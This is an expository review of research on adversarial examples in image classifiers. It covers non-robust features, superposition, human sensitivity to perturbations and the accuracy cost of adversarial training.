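Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much the result of the random version of the experiment depends on visible features that the attack had slightly strengthened. He took the ten category scores of a robust linear classifier for CIFAR-10. Because the scores are linear, he could verify by calculation that they were robust to perturbations of length 0.25. He then trained a new linear classifier on the relabelled images, using only those ten scores as inputs.

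With random targets, this classifier got 23.5% of ordinary test images right. Robust features therefore account for some of the accuracy in the random version, and 23.5% is a minimum because a deeper network could extract more from them. (Goh compared this figure with an accuracy of 88%, which matches the ImageNet result. The CIFAR-10 result was 63.3%.) With permuted targets, the classifier scored 6.8%, which is worse than guessing. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had built the permuted set partly because robust features could contribute in the random one, and Goh agreed that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the accuracy in the permuted version.

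In a second comment, Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, asked what such features might look like. He considered linear features, which multiply the pixel values by a list of weights a and rescale the result to a variance of 1. If an attacker may make changes of length ε, the usefulness that survives the attack is

E[ y · f(x) ] − ε‖a‖ / sd(a·x)

The first term is the feature's correlation with the label, and the second is how much the attacker can reduce it. The second term is large when images vary little in the direction a, so that the standard deviation sd(a·x) is small.

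Goh looked for useful but fragile features that distinguish photographs of trucks from photographs of frogs. He split the variation among the photographs into separate directions and found that the directions corresponding to fine detail were both less useful and less robust. No single direction was both highly useful and fragile, so he had to combine directions to construct such features.

One way to build a useful but fragile feature is to add up many weak ones. In an invented example, 100 uncorrelated directions each have a standard deviation of 0.01 and a correlation of 0.08 with the label, which makes each nearly useless alone. Their sum has a correlation of 0.8. An attacker with a budget of 0.02 can lower the average product of the label and the standardized sum by 2, from 0.8 to −1.2. The other way is to mix a reliable feature with a fragile one that predicts nothing. Goh considered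 it a flaw that the definition admits such mixtures. Engstrom and colleagues agreed, but pointed to the permuted result as evidence that the perturbations contain more than that. The perturbations may therefore add something more like many faint regularities that are informative only together than a single hidden pattern for "frog".

### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Nakkiran showed that an attacker can also avoid useful features. He trained one network f to attack and ten more of the same design, f₁ to f₁₀, from different random starting weights. He then looked for a perturbation δ that made f choose the target category t while the other ten still gave the correct label y:

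minimise L(f, x + δ, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x + δ, y)

The perturbations fooled f almost every time but hardly ever fooled a new network that had played no part in the search. Nakkiran also repeated the permuted experiment with them. These are his results for a limit of 8/255 per pixel value:

| Perturbations | Fool the attacked network | Fool a new network | Correct after training on them | Next category in the list after training on them |
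|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attack | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

A network trained on Nakkiran's images learned to recognise the visible animal and name the next one in the list, and little else.

Nakkiran also constructed a task in which the data contain no fragile pattern. The images are all black or all white, with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. If black is −1 and white is +1, a simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. Nakkiran trained a deep network on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel was then enough to change the network's classification of almost every test image. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust, so the vulnerability came from memorising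 the wrong labels.

Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that some of the vulnerability comes from features that help with the task, so fixing the faults in networks will not remove it. Nakkiran's experiments don't contradict that claim. But his attack and the standard one both make a network give a familiar object a strange label, so nobody can tell from the label alone which kind of perturbation caused it.

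Nakkiran also objected that the definition of a non-robust feature is empty. For any robust feature, one can define another that has the same value on every image in the data and a different value on slightly perturbed images. The second feature is useful and non-robust by definition, whatever the data are like. Like "green" and "grue", the two features differ only on unobserved cases. So the definition alone can't establish that fragile patterns are part of the data, and that conclusion has to rest on what new networks learn from the perturbations.

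### Copying through wrong labels

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, used images without perturbations. He trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes, until it classified 63.1% of test images correctly, and had it label the training photographs. He then trained a new network on only the 18,768 photographs that the first had mislabeled, keeping the wrong labels. The new network still classified 49.7% of the test images correctly.

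In a stranger version, a network that recognised handwritten digits labelled small pictures of clothes as digits, such as a dress as an 8. A new network trained only on these pictures and labels then recognised 91% of real handwritten digits.

Wallace explained both results as distillation, which means training one network to imitate another's outputs. Even a network's wrong outputs carry information about how it works, so a new network trained on them partly copies the first. On this view, the relabelling experiment is another case of this copying, which can happen without the perturbations.

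Engstrom and colleagues accepted this in one sense. The new network often had a different architecture, so it could not be copying the first network's weights, but it could be learning the same features. A half-trained network may call a horse on grass a frog because frogs often appear against green. A new network that learns "green means frog" from this mistake will get some real frogs right. Copying a feature improves accuracy on new photographs only if the feature predicts the category in them. They added that the labels in Nakkiran's set matched the attacked network's outputs just as well, yet the new network trained on that set learned nothing useful.

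In one of Wallace's examples, the data had no real pattern to learn. He gave 32 random points random labels and trained a small network to memorise them. A second network, trained only on adversarial versions with wrong labels, recovered 23 of the 32 original labels. It must have copied arbitrary features of the first network's decision boundary. But Wallace tested it on the same points that the first network had memorised. CIFAR-10's test photographs were new to both networks, so copying an arbitrary boundary would not help classify them. The reply therefore seems right, and Wallace's results mainly show that learning from wrong labels is less mysterious than it sounds. Researchers still need to explain how so much information can fit into changes that people can't see.

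### Fine detail and parts of visible things

Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer pointed out in another comment in the Distill discussion that ordinary photographs already contain useful information that people don't notice. An image combines slow variations in brightness, such as the shading of a sky, with rapid ones, such as fine texture, which are called high-frequency patterns. Hendrycks and Gilmer described networks that researchers had trained and tested on ImageNet photographs containing only the highest frequencies. These pictures look plain grey to people, but the networks still chose the correct category out of 1,000 for about half of them.

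No attacker put these patterns in the data, so they are good evidence that the data contain predictive features people overlook. Hendrycks and Gilmer concluded more broadly that networks rely on many kinds of superficial correlations, and that small perturbations expose only some of them. Adversarial training may replace one kind with another. In one test, it made networks more resistant to high-frequency changes but lowered their accuracy on foggy images from 85.7% to 55.3%. Engstrom and colleagues welcomed the finding about high frequencies as support for their view.

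A useful pattern that people overlook may still be related to what they see. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon distinguish dataset artefacts, which have nothing to do with the visible animal, from small details of the animal itself, such as the texture of a dog's nose. Such a detail may look meaningless on its own and be easy for an attacker to alter, but it occurs with the larger shape that people recognise.

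To look for such pieces, they trained networks on relabelled images, which should teach only non-robust features, and tested them on images filtered through a robust network, which should contain only robust ones. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the networks should have failed. Networks trained with random targets scored between 21% and 23% on CIFAR-10 images filtered through networks of various robustness. Networks trained with permuted targets scored between 11% and 14%, even though any robust features they had learned should have pushed their scores below chance.

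These last figures are barely above the 10% expected from guessing. The test also depends on the filter having removed the non-robust features, and Crawford and colleagues found that a network trained on filtered images still learns non-robust features. The filter may have missed some of them, or it may be impossible to remove the small pieces without removing the animal, as Springer and colleagues would predict. Their idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is still thin. If it is right, networks and people differ less than they seem to, because a network that relies on nose texture is using a feature of the dog, though not one that people would mention.

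### Features that depend on the training task

If non-robust features were simply part of the data, we might expect them to be useful to networks trained for other purposes too. Li, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* with three training methods that don't use category labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same image, masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion training teaches it to remove noise.

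They used supervised networks, meaning ones trained on labels, to build one set of images containing robust features and another containing non-robust ones. They trained new networks on each set with each method, then fitted a simple linear classifier to the networks' outputs and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieves with ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the methods was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust features, although the non-robust features had worked well for supervised training.

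Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between training methods. Attacking the contrastive objective lowered accuracy on the classification task only from 78.5% to 70.3%, whereas attacking the classification objective lowered it to 0.8%. A simplified version of the contrastive attack transferred better, lowering accuracy to 33.2%. Non-robust features taken from a contrastive network were useful mostly for contrastive training.

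Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to a training method and not "real" features. The claim that they are not real goes too far, because a faint pattern can predict the label "frog" well and still be of little use for filling in a missing patch. Training a network to fill in patches does not reward keeping such a pattern, so its absence from that network's outputs is no evidence that it is missing from photographs of frogs. But the experiments do undermine general claims about how neural networks process images. Supervised classifiers are only one kind of network, and the features they share may reflect the task of assigning labels as much as the photographs.

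### Features that overlap inside the network

Another explanation places the weakness in how a network stores its features. Researchers who study the inner workings of networks often describe a feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activations. A layer with n neurons has room for only n directions at right angles to one another. If most features are absent from most images, a network can store many more by letting the directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. When it reads off feature j, it then gets

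aⱼ + sum over other features i of aᵢ (vᵢ·vⱼ)

where aᵢ is the strength of feature i and vᵢ is its direction. The sum is interference. It is usually small on natural images, because few features are active at once. An attacker can nudge many unrelated features a little, each in the direction that adds to the target. This is the arithmetic of Goodfellow and colleagues' linear account, applied to stored features as well as pixels.

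Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained small networks to compress an input into m numbers and then decide which of k categories the input had the most evidence for. When m equalled k, the directions representing the categories didn't overlap, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded without changing the right answer. When m was smaller than k, attacks succeeded and closely followed the direction that the overlaps predict.

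Their simplest case has seven categories stored in two dimensions. Suppose the seven directions are evenly spaced around a circle, and an attacker wants to turn one category into its neighbour. By their formula, the attacker changes the evidence for each category in proportion to vᵢ·(v_target − v_source). This is 0.38 for the target, but 0.85 and 0.68 for the next two categories round the circle. The source and target together account for only about 11% of the perturbation's squared length. The rest changes the evidence for other categories, which would help explain why perturbations look like noise.

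Superposition is another possible explanation for why attacks transfer between networks. When Stevinson and colleagues made the inputs for different categories independent, each network arranged its directions differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When strong correlations in the data forced every network into nearly the same arrangement, 98% transferred. The overlaps are in the network, but the data determine which features overlap. So transfer alone does not prove that a perturbation contains the target's own features.

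The evidence from real image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10. When the ten categories were represented in two dimensions, the overlaps between them predicted an attack's side effects on other categories with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16. They conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary to make a network vulnerable.

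Gorton and Owen Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, make the stronger claim that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In small artificial networks with 100 features and 20 neurons, they found that networks with more superposition were more vulnerable, and that adversarial training reduced superposition. They could not measure superposition directly in ResNet18, a real image classifier, so they trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that tries to rebuild a layer's activations from a few features at a time. It rebuilt the activations of robust networks more accurately, which they took as a sign of less superposition. But a robust network that had dropped its non-robust features would also have fewer features to rebuild, so the theory of Ilyas and colleagues predicts much the same result.

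Later work complicates the link. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) finds that adversarial training reduces superposition when the task is demanding for the network's size, but lets the number of features grow when the task is easy. A survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), describes the evidence from deep networks as more indirect than the evidence from toy models. It is also unclear how thoroughly real networks mix their features. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that individual neurons in certain layers of language models describe the computation as sparsely as the features that autoencoders extract. If the same holds for image classifiers, single neurons may mix features less than the superposition account suggests. Features could still overlap elsewhere, since transformers pass information between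 those wide layers through a narrower channel. In Stevinson and colleagues' vision transformers, the wide layers have 1,536 neurons and the channel has 384 dimensions.

Superposition also has to account for the relabelling experiment. Gorton and Lewis suggest that perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful features, which a new network can learn from. This is possible, since the attacker in the seven-category example adds some evidence for the target. But they did not test it, and if an attack worked purely by interference, a new network would learn from it a combination of features that real frogs don't have.

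### Which adversarial examples bear on similarity

Adversarial examples have more than one cause, and Crawford and colleagues proposed a way to tell which one applies to a given example. They trained four copies of the attacked network from different starting weights and compared the copies' average output on the image before and after the perturbation. They divided this difference by the typical difference between ordinary images of the two categories. A score near 1 means the copies also treat the image as having changed category, while a score near 0 means the perturbation exploits a fault specific to the attacked network.

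For a standard network on CIFAR-10, the share of successful attacks scoring below 0.1 depended heavily on the budget:

| Limit per pixel value | Successful attacks scoring below 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% |

The two kinds also respond differently to image changes and to training. Crawford and colleagues applied small rotations, crops and colour changes to perturbed images. Standard adversarial examples kept the target label 95% of the time, while examples made by Nakkiran's method kept it 4% of the time and most went back to the correct label. A training method that favours weights that can change slightly with little effect on the loss made the one-network faults much rarer. It did not make the shared features harder to alter, whereas adversarial training made them about four times harder.

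A high score is a reason to suspect a predictive feature, but the four copies have the same architecture and training method as the attacked network, so their agreement could come from this shared design or from similar overlaps between features. The permuted relabelling experiment is a better test of whether there is a predictive feature, though it works on whole collections of images and can't be used to confirm the feature in any single image.

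An adversarial example that fools one network and none of its copies reflects a mistake by that network and is no evidence about similarity. Examples that fool other networks because of interference are evidence about which categories a network stores close together, and networks partly agree with people about which categories are similar. For example, Stevinson and colleagues found that their classifiers placed cats relatively close to dogs. The best evidence that networks judge similarity differently from people comes from perturbations that teach a new network to recognise unaltered photographs, even though the visible objects in its training images don't match their labels. These perturbations show that supervised classifiers can sort images by features that people don't appear to use. On CIFAR-10, such perturbations are hardest to find when the image can be changed only slightly, so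 the examples with the smallest changes, which look most impressive, are also the most likely to reflect a single network's mistake.

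## Whether people respond to the same perturbations

The argument that networks judge similarity differently from people depends on people not relying on the features that mislead networks. The early papers on adversarial examples did not test this, and people can be influenced by a change they don't notice.

Asking people to name a perturbed picture is a poor test of whether the perturbation affects them. They will still say "panda" if the rest of the picture outweighs the perturbation, which may nevertheless have some effect. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, call the information about the original object the predominant signal and the information added by the perturbation the subordinate signal. The subordinate signal usually decides the label in a standard network, while the predominant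 signal decides it in people under ordinary conditions. The terms describe how much each signal influences a response and do not imply that the brain processes them separately. To find out whether the subordinate signal affects people at all, an experimenter has to weaken the predominant signal or make it useless for the task.

### Pictures shown for a fraction of a second

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision*, weakened the predominant signal by showing people pictures very briefly. Each of 38 participants saw a picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by ten flashes of random high-contrast patterns, then pressed one of two buttons to choose between cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage. At this speed people make mistakes even with unaltered photographs, so a slight influence can change their error rate.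 The short exposure also leaves less time for later stages of vision to send signals back to earlier ones, which probably makes the brain work more like the networks in the experiment.

Nobody can calculate the gradient of a human brain, so Elsayed and colleagues relied on perturbations transferring from networks to people. They designed the perturbations to fool ten convolutional networks at once, because a perturbation that fools many networks is more likely to fool another one. They also added a layer that blurs a picture away from its centre, roughly as the eye does. Each pixel value could change by at most 32 on a scale from 0 to 255 (ε = 32). For the main comparison, they kept only the images that fooled all ten networks.

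As a control, Elsayed and colleagues turned the same perturbation upside down before adding it to the picture. A flipped perturbation is just as large and contains the same patterns, but it no longer lines up with the objects in the picture. They tested both versions on two networks that they had not used in the attack. The original perturbations changed these networks' answers on 57% to 89% of images, depending on the network and the categories, while the flipped ones changed them on at most 1.5%.

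People also made more mistakes with the original perturbations than with the flipped ones. Veerabadran and colleagues, who include many of the same researchers, later reported these data again and put the average difference at 4 to 9 percentage points. The difference was much larger for some pictures. The slides *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time Limited Humans* include one such picture. Two of the seven people who saw it unaltered called it a cat, compared with all seven who saw it with the original perturbation and one of the six who saw it with the flipped one. The researchers chose this picture as an illustration, so it is not typical.

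People might make more mistakes on perturbed pictures only because the perturbation makes the pictures less clear. Elsayed and colleagues therefore included trials in which neither answer was correct, such as a choice between "cat" and "dog" for a picture of something else. They perturbed each picture towards one of the two wrong answers, and people chose that answer more than half the time in all three groups of categories. The bias was significant only when people answered quickly.

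A perturbation as large as ε = 32 could also work by hiding parts of the picture. If it lines up with a dog's muzzle, it may cover the detail that people need to tell a dog from a cat, while the flipped version covers something less important. When Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat-and-dog task with 50 people and no time limit, the error rate was 13.5% with the original perturbations and 8.9% with the flipped ones. Because a difference remained without a time limit, hidden detail may explain part of the effect in the timed experiment. It may even contribute when both answers are wrong, since removing a particular detail can make an animal look more like one wrong answer than the other.

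Large perturbations also make people's responses harder to interpret. Elsayed and colleagues show a picture of a cat that looks strikingly like a dog after the attack, even to someone who has plenty of time to look. They note that it is hard to say what such a picture shows, since it is no longer a photograph of an actual scene. If the perturbation makes a dog visible, a person who sees a dog is not responding to the faint patterns that make adversarial examples puzzling.

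### Guessing the machine's label

Another approach uses images that have hardly any predominant signal. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) worked mainly with fooling images, which are patterns that resemble no particular object but are confidently labelled as one by a network. For example, the network AlexNet labelled a round golden blob "bagel". Fooling images allow a direct test of whether people and networks associate the same visible features with the same words, although they are not adversarial examples in the usual sense, because there is no original object for people to go on seeing.

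Zhou and Firestone recruited 1,800 people online for eight experiments. In most of the experiments, they told participants that a machine had labelled the images and asked them to guess its labels. In the first experiment, participants saw 48 fooling images, each with AlexNet's label and a label taken at random from another image. They chose AlexNet's label 74% of the time. Other experiments used coloured static, handwritten digits with a few altered pixels, photographs with a small patch of noise in one corner, and computer-generated objects with misleading textures.

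For most experiments, Zhou and Firestone reported how many participants agreed with the machine more often than chance. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) used the same data to calculate how often the average participant agreed.

| Images and task | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images, machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
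| Fooling images, machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Fooling images, guess the machine's label from 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Fooling images, "What is this?", 48 labels | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Coloured static, eight images | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits, nine wrong answers | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a noisy corner, two labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
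| Objects with misleading textures, two labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The two measures can differ greatly. With 48 images and 48 labels, someone who guesses will match the machine about once. Zhou and Firestone counted anyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the machine, along with half of those who had exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that 45% of participants would have passed this test if they had been blindfolded. About 90% of the real participants passed, which is good evidence that they were not just guessing. But none of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels matched the machine on half the images.

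The photographs with a noisy corner had some of the highest agreement. The researchers who invented that attack had already noticed that the noise sometimes looks like a miniature version of the target. The digits are the closest to ordinary adversarial examples, and on these the average participant did only slightly better than guessing.

Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were making educated guesses from colour or outline. One fooling image, which a network labelled "volcano", contains a fluorescent orange curve. A person choosing between "volcano" and three random labels can rule out anything that isn't orange or glowing. So the researchers showed 100 people ten fooling images with alternative labels that shared such features, such as "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" for "volcano". They agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing.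 Another 100 people saw the same images with random alternatives and agreed 49.8% of the time.

How often people agreed with the network also depended on which images they saw. For each of ten labels, Dujmović and colleagues had several fooling images that a network classified with equal confidence. They asked 100 people which image looked most and which looked least like the named object. A new group shown the most similar images agreed with the network far more often than chance, while a group shown the least similar ones agreed less often than chance. When the researchers made their own images of static by gradient descent, people did not match any of them to its label significantly more often than chance. Images that fooled at least nine out of ten networks were no easier for people. With competing labels, people chose the networks' answer less often than chance.

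Firestone, who reviewed an earlier draft of Dujmović and colleagues' paper for eLife, replied that his conclusion had been modest. Other researchers had called fooling images "totally unrecognizable to human eyes", and he argued that agreement above chance refutes this, whichever measure is used. He also objected that researchers who choose competing labels by eye will find ones that other people prefer. He accepted that agreement on the new static images was at chance.

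Both sides can be right because they asked different questions. Zhou and Firestone showed that people can see some of what leads a network to its label. Dujmović and colleagues showed that agreement between people and networks is low, and the degree of agreement matters more for comparing similarity structures. Someone who chooses "table lamp" for the orange curve has still responded to the curve, but to a person the curve fits many objects, while the network picked "volcano" out of 1,000 categories with more than 99% confidence.

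Zhou and Firestone suggest that the disagreement may come partly from the limited answers a network can give. A person can say that a cloud looks like a dog without thinking that it looks to be a dog. A classifier has to choose a label for every image, so it can't express this difference. On this view, networks may capture what things look like without distinguishing that from what they are, and "bagel" may only mean that the blob looks more like a bagel than like anything else on the network's list of labels.

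This account is reasonable for fooling images, for which no label on the list is correct. It works less well for the panda, because "panda" is on the list and people think the picture both shows a panda and looks like one. Zhou and Firestone doubted that people could see a gibbon in that picture even if forced to choose, though they thought the limits of human eyesight might be the reason.

### Two versions of the same picture

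Veerabadran and colleagues tested much smaller perturbations. They showed people two altered versions of the same photograph side by side and asked, for example, which one looked more like a cat. Participants could look for as long as they wanted. Both versions showed the same main object, such as a vase, so that object couldn't help them choose.

A simple model shows how this works. Suppose that a picture's resemblance to a cat, as a person judges it, is

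a·P + b·S + noise

where P is the evidence from the visible object, S is the evidence from the perturbation, and a and b are the weights that the person gives them. For two versions of the same vase, a·P is equal and drops out. The choice then depends only on b(S₁ − S₂) and the noise. Over enough trials, any b above zero will produce a measurable preference, even if b is tiny compared with a.

The researchers made the perturbations by attacking six ImageNet networks together, changing each pixel value by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps. The smallest limit is about twice the one in the panda demonstration. Participants were at home with different screens, so the attack had to keep working when the picture was rotated, shifted or shrunk. Each person made 96 choices, plus eight with an obvious answer to check that they were paying attention. The table describes the three main experiments with their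 original numbers, using a cat and a vase as examples. The last column gives 95% confidence intervals for the average over all four limits.

| Experiment | First version | Second version | Participants | Choices matching the networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Cat, perturbed to be more cat-like | Same cat, perturbed to be less cat-like | 389 | 53–55% |
| 3 | Vase, perturbed towards "cat" | Same vase, with that perturbation mirrored left to right | 396 | 55–57% |
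| 4 | Vase, perturbed towards "cat" | Same vase, perturbed towards "truck" | 389 | 55–57% |

Each design has a weakness that another avoids. In Experiment 2, the question is easy to understand, but the attack might make a cat more cat-like just by sharpening the picture. Experiment 3 compares perturbations of the same size and pattern, but one that lines up with the picture may be easier to see. A separate test confirmed that images with aligned perturbations looked more distorted than those with mirrored ones, although further analysis indicated that people were not choosing on that basis.

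Experiment 4 is the most convincing. Participants saw the same kind of pair with two different questions, such as which picture was more like a cat and which was more like a truck, and their choices changed with the question. Someone who always preferred the sharper or more damaged picture would choose the same one both times. The drawback is that the question sounds absurd when neither picture looks anything like a cat. *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024) reports that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily.

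Participants in all three experiments were biased towards the networks' answer for every category tested. At ε = 2, participants in Experiment 4 chose the networks' answer 52% of the time. The bias grew with the size of the perturbation. Since the average over the four values of ε was about 56%, the figure for ε = 16 must have been about 57% or higher.

Several checks make a simpler explanation of the bias unlikely. People made few mistakes when they classified single pictures perturbed at ε = 16, so the perturbations had not visibly turned vases into cats. The bias did not come from a few unusual pictures, and it disappeared when the researchers shuffled the data. They also found no evidence that more noticeable perturbations had a larger effect.

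The researchers also compared people with a network that they had not used to make the perturbations. Pairs that produced a stronger bias in this network tended to produce a stronger one in people too, with correlations of 0.13, 0.29 and 0.18 in the three experiments. These correlations are low, but each pair's score comes from an average of only about 24 human judgements. Chance would typically move the score by about ten percentage points, which is more than the bias itself. Even a close match between people and the network would therefore have produced a weak correlation.

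### The role of edges and shapes

Elsayed and colleagues noticed that their attacks often weakened or strengthened the edges of objects, changed textures, and used dark areas, where small changes are easier to see. These patterns may indicate which parts of a perturbation affect people, if any do, but the researchers did not test this.

Veerabadran and colleagues compared convolutional networks, which build up their response from small neighbouring regions of the picture, with self-attention networks, which let distant parts of the picture affect each other directly. Both kinds were trained on the same data and had similar ImageNet accuracy (86.3% and 86.6%). The self-attention networks relied somewhat more on shape, with a shape bias of 46.9% on a test with altered textures, compared with 41.7% for the convolutional networks.

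In a version of Experiment 4, people followed the perturbations from the convolutional networks 51.5% of the time and those from the self-attention networks 52.5% of the time. This difference could easily be due to chance. In a fifth experiment, 396 people saw pairs of pictures, one perturbed using each kind of network, with both perturbed by up to 16 steps towards the same category. They chose the self-attention version as the better example of that category about 60% to 63% of the time.

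The perturbations from the self-attention networks contained more edges, which often aligned with edges in the photograph. The more the two pictures in a pair differed in edges, the more people tended to prefer the one with more edges, although the correlation was only 0.16. Veerabadran and colleagues take this as a sign that networks that rely on shape are closer to human perception.

The direct comparison lacks the safeguard of Experiment 4, however. Both perturbations were aimed at the same category, so the comparison couldn't test whether participants' preference depended on the question. They may have picked whichever picture had more visible structure, regardless of the category they were asked about. The researchers ruled out a difference in overall brightness and contrast, but not a difference in visible structure. The experiment makes it plausible that faint edges and shapes influence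 people's choices, but doesn't show that they make a vase look specifically like a cat.

### What a small bias can establish

At ε = 2, people made the choice the perturbation was meant to produce 52% of the time, while a network not used in the attack did so 85.3% of the time in the same kind of task. If the perturbation determined the choice on a fraction s of trials and the rest were coin tosses, the expected rate would be 50% + s/2. The human rate then corresponds to an effect on 4% of trials, and the network's rate to an effect on about 71%. Inattentive participants would push the human rate towards 50%, but Veerabadran and colleagues consider this a minor factor.

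This comparison still understates the difference, because paired choices remove the competition between the two signals. In the model above, paired choices can show that b is greater than zero, but not how b compares with a. Comparing a and b requires having people and networks classify one picture at a time. When they do, people nearly always name the original object, even at ε = 16, while networks largely switch to the attacker's category. So even if people and networks use the same two signals, they weight them very differently.

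The third premise is therefore too strong if it means that adversarial perturbations have no effect on people. A weaker version, that people give much less weight to whatever the perturbations contain, fits all four studies. This is enough to conclude that the similarity structures differ, because two perceivers with the same features but different weights will disagree about which pictures are alike. But the difference is one of degree, and it does not support the idea that networks respond to something people cannot perceive at all.

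People's bias towards the same category as the networks would be hard to explain if the perturbations exploited only faults that networks share. Veerabadran and colleagues argue that the shared sensitivity comes from complex statistical patterns in natural images, since perturbations from both convolutional and self-attention networks affect people, even though the two kinds of network work differently. This agrees with Ilyas and colleagues' view that many perturbations contain features that really predict the category.

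But the features that affect people may not be the ones that mislead networks. An attack can slightly strengthen ordinary visible features of the target as well as add non-robust ones, as Goh found with the relabelled images. The perturbations in the human experiments had to fool several networks at once, and those in the paired choices also had to still work when the image was rotated or shrunk. Both requirements probably favour less fragile features. If a perturbation makes the edge of a vase slightly more like the edge of an ear, people may detect that and ignore the rest of the perturbation. The paired-choice experiments have no equivalent of the permuted labels that Ilyas and colleagues used to separate the two kinds of feature.

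The result at ε = 2 therefore has two possible explanations. People may use the same non-robust features as networks but give them little weight, or they may respond only to faint traces of the features they normally use. The preference for perturbations with more edges fits the second explanation a little better, and so does the fact that perturbations made with robust networks affect people's choices much more.

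## What adversarial training does to the features a network uses

Adversarial training makes a network drop non-robust features because putting weight on them raises the loss under attack. For a linear classifier with two categories, one can calculate which features will be dropped.

With a label y of +1 or −1, the margin y(w·x) is positive when the classifier's answer is right. If an attacker can move every input value by ε, the average margin under attack is

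sum over inputs i of ( wᵢcᵢ − ε|wᵢ| )

where cᵢ = E[y·xᵢ] measures how well input i predicts the label. Suppose ε is 0.02. If cᵢ is 0.1, putting weight on input i adds more to the margin than the attacker can take away. If cᵢ is 0.01, the same weight does more harm than good, and the classifier is better off without it.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that the budget therefore acts as a threshold on how predictive a feature must be to be used. They trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that barely correlated with the digit, while adversarial training gave none to pixels below a certain correlation. Ordinary training on only the most strongly correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier, and it withstood attacks better than the adversarially trained one,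 so in this simple case the choice of features accounts for the robustness.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

A network that gives up predictive features should do worse on unaltered images. Tsipras and colleagues constructed an artificial task in which this loss of accuracy is unavoidable. One input equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. Each of the many other inputs is almost useless alone, because its mean is only slightly above or below zero, depending on the label, and its standard deviation is 1.

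Suppose there are 10,000 of these weak inputs, each with a mean of 0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other. Their average has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can move each input by 0.06 can turn a mean of 0.03 into −0.03, which makes the sign of the average wrong 99.9% of the time. This attack hardly affects the first input. Adversarial training yields a classifier that uses only the first input and is right 95% of the time, with or without an attack.

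A more sophisticated classifier can't do much better. After the attack, the weak inputs look exactly as they would for the other category. The classifier therefore has to treat an attacked +1 case in which the first input is right the same as an ordinary −1 case in which that input is wrong. The first input is right 19 times as often as it is wrong, so a classifier with an ordinary error rate of δ has an accuracy of at most 19δ under attack. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can reach at most 19% under attack, and one with 96% can reach at most 76%.

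An accurate and robust classifier of photographs may be possible, since people recognise objects accurately and resist most small perturbations. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score lower than networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because networks use brittle features that people ignore. They add that even if a perfect classifier exists, current networks may get part of their accuracy from non-robust features and would lose that part in adversarial training.

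Their CIFAR-10 networks did become less accurate as the training budget grew:

| Limit per pixel value | Robust network, no attack | Robust network, attacked | Standard network, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.6% | 69.9% | 1.0% |
| 4/255 | 86.5% | 57.8% | 0.1% |
| 8/255 | 79.6% | 41.9% | 0.0% |

The standard network scored 92.2% without an attack. With very few training images, adversarial training can instead improve ordinary accuracy. It did so on small samples of MNIST, but the advantage disappeared as the samples grew.

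Robust networks are still less accurate on ordinary images than standard ones. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared published robust networks with standard networks of the same or a similar design. The 30 robust ImageNet networks, all matched to standard networks of exactly the same design, were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate. The average gap was 7.6 points for CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255, and 17.5 points for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 categories, or 14.0 if only exact matches count. Standard networks show a related pattern. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 of them on ImageNet, and its results indicate that the more accurate ones tend to be fooled by smaller perturbations.

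The trade-off is expected if non-robust features are useful, as Ilyas and colleagues concluded from the relabelling experiment. The trade-off is weaker evidence for this than that experiment, because adversarial training is also a harder optimisation problem, and a network may lose accuracy because it solves that problem badly.

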